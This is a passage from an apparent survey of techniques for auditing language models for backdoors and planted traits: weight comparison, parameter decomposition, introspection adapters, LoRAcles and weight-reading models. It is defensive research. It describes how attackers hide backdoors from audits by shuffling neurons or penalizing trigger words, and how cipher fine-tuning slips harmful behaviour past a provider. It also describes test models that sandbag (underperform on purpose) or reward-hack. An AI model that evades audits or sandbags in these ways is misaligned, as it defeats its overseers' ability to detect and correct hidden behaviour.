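| trojan5 | 100% | 100% |

The false positive rate was below 1% with the base model and about 10% without it, so the 7% for trojan1 is no better than chance. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hides the backdoor in some models. An auditor without the base model wouldn't know in advance whether the method would work.

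The base model also has to be clean. If it already contains a backdoor that fine-tuning doesn't change, the same weights appear in both models and cancel out in the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume a harmless base model. Comparing the two models can therefore help check what a third party added, but not what the original developer put there.

An attacker can also shuffle the hidden neurons before publishing the model. This leaves its behaviour unchanged, but subtracting the earlier weights no longer isolates what training changed. If a matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1), swapping them and subtracting the original gives the rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1), even though training has changed nothing. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an auditor could notice the tampering because the difference would be unusually large. However, the size of the difference wouldn't reveal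 the hidden behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that shuffling hid backdoors from their weight-based methods but not from comparisons of activations or outputs. Penalizing the backdoor's words hid backdoors from those comparisons but not from the weight-based methods, and no single method worked against both techniques.

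## Can weights be taken apart into mechanisms a person can understand?

Word lists and singular directions give an auditor clues about what fine-tuning changed, but they don't explain how a model arrives at its answers. An auditor who could read the weights as rules might notice one like "if this string appears, praise this country" without typing the string or comparing the model to its base model. Researchers have explained parts of small models this way, but nobody has yet reported using such an explanation to find an unknown planted trait in a language model.

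### Reading an attention head from its matrices

Elhage and colleagues began with very simple transformers, which had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They noticed that a head's query and key matrices only ever act as a pair. If x is the list of numbers for the current token and y is the list for an earlier one, the attention score between them is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

The value and output matrices also act as a pair. When the head attends to the earlier token, it adds W_O W_V y to the residual stream, scaled by the share of attention that token receives. Multiplying each pair together, then multiplying the result by the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back, gives two tables with a row and a column for every token. One contains the attention scores between tokens, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token.

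Suppose a model has a two-word vocabulary, with "tea" stored as (1, 0) and "more" as (0, 1). The same two coordinates serve as its output scores for those words. One head has W_Q = (0, 2), W_K = (3, 0), W_V = (1, 0), and a W_O that turns a single number n into (4n, 0). The query for "more" is 2 and the key for "tea" is 3, so their attention score is 6. Every other pair scores 0.

| Current token | Score for "tea" | Score for "more" | Effect of attending to the current token later |
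|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0 | 0 | adds 4 to the score of "tea" |
| more | 6 | 0 | none |

In the text "tea more", the head at "more" gives e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or 99.8%, of its attention to "tea". This adds 3.99 to the output score of "tea" and multiplies its odds against "more" by about 54. We can therefore read the rule "after 'more', repeat an earlier 'tea'" from the weights without running any text. The products also avoid an ambiguity described earlier, because W_QᵀW_K stays the same if we change the query matrix and make a cancelling change to the key matrix.

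With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues had to summarize them. They found that most heads in their one-layer models mainly copied earlier tokens. The tables also revealed mistakes. A head that helped the model write "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also made "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because attending to "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current word is "in" or "at". In this small example, the weights revealed an unintended behaviour that a tester might not have thought to check for.

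In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that work together. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They depend on a first-layer head that marks each position with the token before it. Such combinations are harder to read because the second head responds to the first head's output as well as to the original tokens. Ordinary transformers have dozens of layers, and about two-thirds of the weights in a standard one are in MLP layers, which these tables leave out.

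### Superposition

An MLP layer first expands its input into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. Its weights would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one concept, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, attributes this in small networks to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

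Three concepts can share two activations if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The test for a concept is the dot product of the activations with its direction. If only the first concept is present, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves the right answer. If the first two are present, their results are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every result is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

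In this example, all three concepts affect the first number, so a weight attached to that number helps process all three. A backdoor in a large model could similarly share its weights with many harmless functions, so reading those weights one at a time would not reveal it.

The small networks show that superposition can arise in training, but not how common it is in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to several things, from superposition, which is an explanation for it. A network with enough neurons for all its concepts could still spread each concept over several neurons, and each neuron would then respond to several concepts without superposition.

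### Splitting the weights into components

Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate overlapping concepts in a model's activations. Parameter decomposition similarly splits the weights into a sum of components, with the aim that as few as possible are needed for any one input.

The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), needed too much computation and memory, and was too sensitive to its settings, for all but very small models. Each component was a complete set of weights, so it took up as much memory as the model itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that needed fewer computing resources, was more robust, and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. Researchers have used these methods to find mechanisms in superposition, mechanisms spread over several layers, and the induction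 heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial repetition task.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each u_c v_cᵀ is a component with one input direction and one output direction, and Δ is whatever the components leave out. The formula resembles singular value decomposition, but the directions don't have to be at right angles and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the components can represent mechanisms in superposition. Unlike singular value decomposition, the method also chooses components by their effect on the model's final output.

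A second network estimates how much each component matters at each token, giving it a causal importance g from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every component by a number between its g and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A component therefore stays at full strength when g = 1 and can take any strength from zero to full when g = 0.

For example, a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 5) is the sum of a component that triples the first number and a component that multiplies the second by five. For the input (2, 0), the output is (6, 0) regardless of the second component's strength, so the second component can have g = 0. For the input (2, 1), both components are necessary.

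The output has to stay the same for every permitted combination of strengths. Otherwise, the method could miss two components that cancel each other out. If one component pushes the model towards a harmful reply and another pushes it back equally hard, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Under the strict test, both count as important. Checking every combination would take too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and use an optimizer to search for the ones that change the output most.

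Training minimizes a weighted sum of five loss terms.

| Loss term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's output under random component strengths |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging strengths the search finds |
| Importance minimality | High importance values, through the sum of gᵖ with p above 0 |
| Frequency minimality | Components that matter at many tokens, through the sum of gᵖ · log₂(1 + F), where F is a component's total gᵖ over the batch |
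| Delta | A large remainder Δ |

The frequency term discourages merging unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms each matter at eight tokens, with no overlap, they contribute 8 + 8 = 16 to the sum in the importance term whether they are separate components or merged into one. In the frequency term, the separate components contribute 2 × 8 × log₂ 9 = 50.7 and the merged one contributes 16 × log₂ 17 = 65.4, so the penalty is lower when the mechanisms are kept separate.

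The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but left out the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Researchers don't appear to have decomposed a larger language model in full by late 2026. The Llama 3.3 70B models in AuditBench are about a thousand times larger than this one.

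Many of the components have a recognizable role. One in a query matrix responds to certain copula verbs, which are verbs like "is" that link a subject to a description. Together with a component in the key matrix, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Components in attention layers typically span several heads, so analyzing one head at a time, as Elhage and colleagues did, can split up a mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets, and they changed its predictions about emotions by editing components by hand.

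The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With all the components at full strength and Δ removed, the error was 2.72, which the original model had reached after 82% of its training. With only the components whose importance was above 0.5 at each token, the error was 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training. Keeping only the important components therefore loses much of what the model learned.

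The importance estimates also fail when a search looks for strengths of the supposedly unimportant components that damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference between the original and altered outputs by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so some combination of these components has a very large effect. The researchers argue, however, that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

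Backdoors pose a further problem, because the method learns which components matter from ordinary text. If the trigger never appears there, every component of the backdoor can have an importance of zero. Nothing in the training then pushes the backdoor into a component of its own, and part of it could end up in Δ, which the method always treats as removable. Even if the backdoor had its own component, a researcher would have no examples to work out its purpose from. Reading the component's directions directly might help, but the decomposition alone doesn't remove the need for inputs.

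### Training a model to be readable

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read in the first place. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, November 2025) describes models trained so that nearly all their weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so a researcher has far fewer paths to follow.

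Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The small set of neurons and connections that remains, called a circuit, is enough for the task.

In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

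Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A developer could in principle accept this drawback for a model that has to be open to inspection, but that doesn't help someone who has downloaded an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with layers that translate between their activations. Their results are preliminary. An auditor using this approach would have to check that the sparse model had reproduced any hidden trait, and as with parameter decomposition, that is difficult when nobody knows the trigger.

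### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company behind the recent work on parameter decomposition, and helped establish the view he now disputes. He calls his claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study a model's neurons directly, without first separating its concepts.

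A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

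Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. After changing the architecture but keeping the size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. He did not see unrelated concepts forced to share a neuron, which superposition predicts when a model has too few neurons.

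Cammarata proposes that a neuron in a language model starts with one role and gradually takes on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its roles were unrelated.

His most widely quoted figure comes from a preliminary study of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. A neuron can have a different job on each side, so the 90% figure is not quite the share of neurons with a single job.

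The answer also depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata notes that weak activations tend to add related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. When he considered only strong activations in small samples, he judged that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that was in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the debate in *I Can See Everything*, points out that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL. Sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way, so the definition of "one main meaning"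 matters more.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and still considers several of the examples polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*, quotes other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

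Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be reasonable because they measure different things. A researcher may know what makes most neurons active and still not know how the model combines them to choose an answer. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world only when a neuron for socks is also active. Simple labels for the two neurons would not reveal the plan. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question.

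If 2% of the neurons in a million-neuron model were unexplained, that would leave 20,000, which is more than enough to hold a backdoor. Still, an auditor who could reliably label the other 98% would have far fewer neurons to search, as long as the labels covered everything those neurons do.

### Explanations of random networks

A neuron in one large language model responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found words beginning with "pr". This is good evidence that his explanation was right, because he could check it against text he hadn't understood at first. But people who keep looking for a common theme often find one, even among unrelated examples.

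A comment on the Alignment Forum post describes the opposite risk. Entropy, a physical quantity, rises when something warms up and also when two gases mix. Someone who didn't know about entropy and studied a neuron that tracked it would probably conclude that the neuron represented two unrelated concepts. Whether a neuron looks simple therefore depends partly on which concepts the observer knows.

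Running an interpretability method on a network with random weights can show whether the method produces false explanations, because the network has no learned mechanisms to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

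*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with the language model BERT, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran it on 300 film-review sentences and looked for activations related to whether a review was positive or negative. Several of the main activation patterns passed the 5% significance threshold, and a probe predicted whether a review was positive or negative better than chance.

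Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but the problem with the probe is harder to fix. A random network scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it, so a probe may still distinguish reviews containing "awful" from those containing "superb". This would show that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network has learned to assess it. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits gave plausible explanations of random networks.

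Even in a trained network, several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Suppose components A and B can each produce the same output on their own. Removing either one changes nothing, so a simple test could suggest that neither matters. Under parameter decomposition's stricter test, A could count as important and B as removable, or the reverse, so that test wouldn't settle the question either. An auditor who found and deleted only A would leave the behaviour intact.

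The basic control is to apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights, and accept a finding only if the trained model's result is clearly stronger. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other controls randomize only one block of the model, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report how much their explanation varies between runs and, when several explanations fit, report all of them.

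The equivalent check for Cammarata's figure would use the same tools and judges to label neurons from a randomized Qwen3-32B. If they also found one main job for a large share of those neurons, the 90% figure would mean much less.

In a search for a hidden trait, a model trained in the same way on the same prompts but without the trait is a better control than a random network, since almost any trained model will differ from a random one. Petrowitsch and colleagues used such models to check their trigger-finding method.

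## Can a language model be trained to say what a set of weights encodes?

After a network is decomposed, a person still has to work out what each component does. Researchers have trained language models to do this work and report the result in ordinary language. One approach adds an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe itself. Another trains a separate model to take the weights as input and answer questions about them without running the fine-tuned model. Both approaches require special training, whereas *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines general-purpose models.

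A correct answer doesn't prove that the system has identified the mechanism, meaning the computation that turns a certain input into the behaviour. It may instead have detected a correlate, a feature that usually accompanies the behaviour, such as one strong direction in the weight difference. A correlate can be a good reason to investigate a model, but it may be absent if somebody plants the same behaviour in another way.

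### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They fine-tuned many copies of one base model on different synthetic datasets, so they knew what each copy had learned. A training example consists of one copy, a question about its fine-tuning and the correct answer. They then trained a single LoRA adapter to work on all the copies. With the adapter attached, a matrix in copy i becomes

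W_base + ΔWᵢ + BA

Training changes only B and A. It minimizes the average of −ln p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability that the model gives each token. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. Raising the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8 reduces it to 0.16.

Every copy gets the same question and adapter, so any systematic difference between the copies' answers must come from ΔWᵢ. An auditor can attach the trained adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same question.

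Goel and colleagues tested DIT on reporting hidden behaviours and on summarizing knowledge that fine-tuning had added. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) repeated the hidden-behaviour test with Google's Gemma 3 1B. Each of 4,760 copies acted as a fan of some topic, such as Star Wars, but only when a prompt began with a particular prefix. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and asked the other 100, "What topic have you been trained on?" The answers averaged close to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

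DIT can therefore reveal the topic behind a backdoor without anyone typing the trigger. But the question is only about the topic, so an auditor who learns that it is Star Wars still doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. The copies were also very uniform, since they had all answered the same questions in the same way except for the topic. The adapter could therefore succeed by learning where this kind of fine-tuning stores its topic. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DIT did not generalize to new kinds of behaviour.

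Boëlle and colleagues also tried the method on 987 ordinary language tasks, such as translating Gujarati into Marathi. Average grades for Gemma 3 1B were about 3.9 when the training copies had rank-1 updates and 4.5 to 4.6 when they had rank-64 updates. The adapter had not been trained on the 90 test models, but it had already learned the correct descriptions from other models for the same 90 tasks, which made the test easier.

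### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues extended DIT to larger models and a wider range of behaviours. They built 682 training models in eight categories and trained one adapter, which they call an introspection adapter, across all of them. Most of their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
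| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractions |
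| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

For most categories, the researchers gave a model a system prompt that described the behaviour and collected replies that showed it. They took steps to stop the adapter from relying on accidental clues. For example, they rewrote the training replies for models that follow a rule of thumb to remove any statement of the rule. For the rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behaviour.

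They also added a second stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), to discourage invented behaviours. DPO trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They ran the adapter on models they had kept out of the first stage, and a language model graded its descriptions from 1 to 10. Each pair consisted of a description graded at least 7 and one graded at least two points lower.

The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues tested on AuditBench used six of the eight categories, leaving out sandbagging and obscured harmful behaviour. The AuditBench agent identified the planted behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that uses a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for the best text tool on their corrected and retrained version of the benchmark. If Shenoy and colleagues compared their adapter with results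 from the earlier version, its lead over text tools may be smaller than it looks.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested introspection adapters on models from other audits. Nine of these models had been taught a cipher and then trained on encrypted harmful requests and replies. Someone could use this method to attack a company's fine-tuning service, because the company would see only harmless or unreadable data. The adapter's answers were automatically summarized into five guesses per model. In 57.8% of attempts, the guesses included the model's willingness to answer harmful requests, and they did so at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter never mentioned the cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write.

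Another test used a reconstruction of the reward-hacking model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Its answers never included the reward-hacking objective that connects these behaviours, so an auditor would still have to work that out.

### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues also describe the adapter's false positive rate as high. It tends to report behaviours from its training set in models that have none of them, especially in the original model before any fine-tuning. The researchers had no harmless fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B to use as controls, so there is no measured false positive rate to compare with the adapter's 59% success rate on AuditBench.

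Models with an introspection adapter can fail to report sandbagging, or report it falsely. One test used two sandbagging models from an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbagging reliably. With the adapter attached, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers. Models with other harmful behaviours but no sandbagging did so in 15.8%.

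The difference could be a real signal, but the details were mostly wrong. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless it received a password. That answer closely resembles the adapter's training examples and doesn't match what the models did. The researchers also warn that the sandbagging models might share some unrelated feature with the training set, such as their style of reply.

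An auditor may get more reliable answers by asking about one behaviour at a time. Shenoy and colleagues trained another version of the adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, and it was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had the behaviour described in a question. With this method, however, auditors can only detect behaviours they think to ask about.

### What do the self-descriptions depend on?

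Very small adapters can be enough to get a model to describe itself. In Qwen3 14B, a single steering vector at layer 20 made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common. A rank-1 adapter in one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Such small additions are unlikely to contain a procedure for analyzing weights, so Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already in the model's activations and the adapter mainly gets the model to state it.

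Their results also suggest that the model does not describe the mechanism behind its behaviour. If a question contains no trigger, the backdoor's computation is probably not running while the model answers, so the description would have to come from some other trace of the fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its subject that appear even when the model processes unrelated text. These might be enough to name a behaviour but not to explain when or how it occurs.

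The adapter's answers also depend on which models it was trained on. Including the benign role-play models in the training set reduced correct descriptions of the same AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report a harmful behaviour. If most of the training models were harmful, the adapter could instead report harmful behaviour that isn't there.

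Training on more categories helps up to a point. With adapters for Qwen3 14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on new models from the training categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Using a larger model also helps, with rates of 37.7% for Qwen3 0.6B and 77.3% for Qwen3 14B on new models from the training categories.

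Boëlle and colleagues found that the adapter tends to memorize the models it is trained on. They trained it on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' models based on Qwen3 14B. After 300 steps, the adapter had trained on each model about 18 times and its training loss had fallen below 0.01. Its AuditBench performance peaked at about the same point and then declined slightly.

Their remedy, WaXup, makes new training models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

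θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging models that share a base often works because the result keeps some of both behaviours. A language model then combines the two descriptions into one. 520 models provide 134,940 possible pairs without any further fine-tuning.

On AuditBench, WaXup raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, a relative improvement of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. These figures count individual answers, so they aren't comparable with the agent's 59% success rate. On the ordinary language tasks, adding random noise to the weights didn't help, and making each update larger or smaller helped only slightly, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit of averaging.

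The gain was smallest, at 0.36 points, on models that learned a behaviour from documents and then went through KTO, the stronger training against confession. The percentages in *WaXup* imply that only about 8% of answers were correct for this group. Text completion did very well on the Llama versions of these models, so the best tool depends on how the model was trained and perhaps on its base model.

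An introspection adapter might also reveal a trait that is already in the base model, which subtracting the base model's weights cannot do. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour in a model, treated that model as the base and trained the adapter on further fine-tunes of it. They never trained the adapter to report the planted behaviour, but it still did so in 8% of answers for one behaviour and 10% for another, compared with 0% without the adapter. When they instead added the behaviour later, to a clean base, the rates were 22% and 26%. The result covers only two behaviours, but it suggests that self-description could sometimes reveal traits that the original developer put in the base model.

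### LoRAcles

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) instead gave the weight difference to a separate model. This model, called a LoRAcle, is a language model fine-tuned to take LoRA adapter weights as input and answer questions about them.

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tune each adapter on 1 to 22 ordinary documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. This way, nobody has to invent behaviours and plant them. One adapter, for example, was trained on a web page about asthma. When the LoRAcle is asked what the model was trained to know, the correct answer mentions identifying triggers and using an inhaler properly. The LoRAcle was trained on up to 100,000 adapters, far more than the 682 models used to train the introspection adapters.

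*LoRAcle*, a published version for Qwen3-Coder 30B, builds its reader on a frozen copy of the model that the adapters modify. It finds the 16 strongest directions in an adapter's update to each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, which gives 5,376 directions (7 × 48 × 16), each a list of 2,048 numbers. It adds these to the reader's activations at placeholder tokens, using the same formula as activation oracles. The reader already uses those directions in its own residual stream, which may help it interpret them. A LoRAcle for one base model can't interpret directions from another.

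Because the directions come from the product BA, this approach avoids the ambiguity that Han and colleagues identified in raw adapter files.

A control shows that the reader uses the weights. The developers calculated the reader's loss on the correct answers for 181 adapters outside the training set, then calculated it again after replacing each adapter's directions with random numbers or another adapter's directions.

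| Directions given to the reader | Loss |
|---|---|
| The correct adapter's | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| Another adapter's | 2.68 |

The correct adapter and another one differ by about 0.87, so the correct directions make each token of the answer about e^0.87 = 2.4 times as likely, on a geometric average. If the reader had only learned typical answers, swapping the directions would have made little difference. The wrong adapter did worse than random numbers because it pointed the reader to the wrong subject.

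### What have LoRAcles found?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles outperform earlier methods on AuditBench and can detect subtle changes, including those from subliminal learning. They also report that LoRAcles are the first tool with non-trivial success at describing semantic backdoor triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning. DIT and introspection adapters can sometimes describe the behaviour a backdoor produces, but an auditor also needs the trigger to confirm that behaviour.

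In April 2026, the Hugging Face user ceselder posted a development version of a LoRAcle for Qwen3 14B in *blessed_run_2*. It gave six answers about each AuditBench model. At least one answer was correct for 78.6% of the models, and 56.0% of all answers were correct. It also gave four answers about each of 20 backdoored models. At least one answer identified the trigger for 60% of these models, and 30% of all answers were correct.

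The 56.0% is nearly three times WaXup's rate on AuditBench models with the same base, but the two tests used different questions. Also, ceselder chose this version because it did well across these tests. A version from slightly later in the same training run identified the trigger for only 35% of the backdoored models. With so few backdoors, some of that drop could be chance, but the 60% still looks optimistic because ceselder chose the better version.

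The development results also complicate the claim that more training adapters steadily improve performance. In *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, the developers varied the number of adapters used to train LoRAcles for Qwen3 14B. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Training adapters | AuditBench | Backdoor triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 7,500 | 7.1% | 8.8% |
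| 10,000 | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 9.8% | 6.2% |

AuditBench results roughly doubled, with one dip, while trigger results got worse. The trigger test again had only 20 backdoors, so the decline may be partly noise. None of these versions came close to the 56.0% that ceselder's model scored on AuditBench. Much of the difference probably comes from that model's later supervised training and reinforcement learning, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers.

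LoRAcles can also describe some behaviours from full fine-tunes. The software subtracts the base model's weights and keeps the 16 strongest directions in each matrix of the difference, so it requires the base model. A behaviour that depends on weaker directions would be missing from the LoRAcle's input. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles currently report only the most noticeable changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. A LoRAcle might therefore miss a backdoor hidden in a broad update.

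LoRAcles are also prone to hallucination. The version for Qwen3-Coder usually gets the subject of the fine-tuning right but can attach a fact to the wrong person or event. Han and colleagues recommend using weight-reading tools to aid analysis, not to make the final judgment on a model's safety.

### What a LoRAcle can't see

The input to the Qwen3-Coder version lacks information needed to describe a mechanism. Each part of an update pairs an input direction with an output direction, but the reader receives only one of them. It gets the input direction for matrices that bring information into an attention or MLP layer, and the output direction for matrices that write the result back to the residual stream. The input therefore shows what some matrices respond to and what others write, but not which input leads to which output. This might be one reason why the reader attaches facts to the wrong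 names.

The reader's input also omits the sign and strength of the update. The software calculates the input directions from ΔWᵀΔW, which is the same for ΔW and −ΔW, and later rescales each direction to a fixed length. For example, an update with the single row (3, 4) has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Reversing the update to (−3, −4) or making it ten times as strong, (30, 40), gives the reader the same input. The lost sign matters because subtracting an update can weaken a trait that adding it can strengthen.

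Two real fine-tunes for opposite traits would rarely be exact opposites, so the reader might still tell them apart. The shuffled-adapter test shows that the directions carry a lot of information about what a model learned, but that information is closer to a list of subjects than to a set of rules. When the reader describes a trigger correctly, it may therefore be relying on associations between directions and subjects that it learned from other adapters.

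### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read raw weights without a base model for comparison. It reads one-layer transformers that each have about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, and sort four-token sequences into ten classes.

The reader is based on Qwen 2.5 3B. Each row of a target's weight matrices has 8 or 16 numbers. A learned linear layer converts the row into a list of 2,048 numbers, the same size as the reader's activations, and the software adds a label for the matrix the row came from. The reader receives these lists as tokens, one per row, followed by a question.

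Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the reader could use the weights to predict a target's output. When the task was to multiply a matrix by a vector, the reader's accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, for roughly 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. The reader never learned the task without the labels for the matrices.

Simulating a whole MLP layer at once was much harder, and accuracy plateaued at 45%. An MLP layer adds its result to the incoming activations, and a classifier given only those activations was already right 45.1% of the time. The reader had learned to get its correct answers from this correlation, without using the MLP's weights.

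The researchers then split the simulation into five matrix multiplications and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99.0%. This shows that a language model can calculate precisely with weights supplied as input, but because the code determines how the calculations fit together, it doesn't show that the model can work out a network's behaviour on its own.

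### Detecting backdoors after training on harmless faults

For the audit, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader on about 4,400 small transformers without backdoors. Some were clean and others had deliberate faults, such as neurons with all their weights set to zero, random noise in the weights, or unusually large attention matrices. The reader learned to answer 17 questions about each transformer, including whether it had dead neurons and how strong its main attention pathway was.

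Some of these faults closely resemble a backdoor. In one, a particular token pushes the model towards one class wherever it appears. Another adds a single strong direction to the value and output matrices. The reader's training included some of the patterns that backdoors tend to leave, but no complete backdoor.

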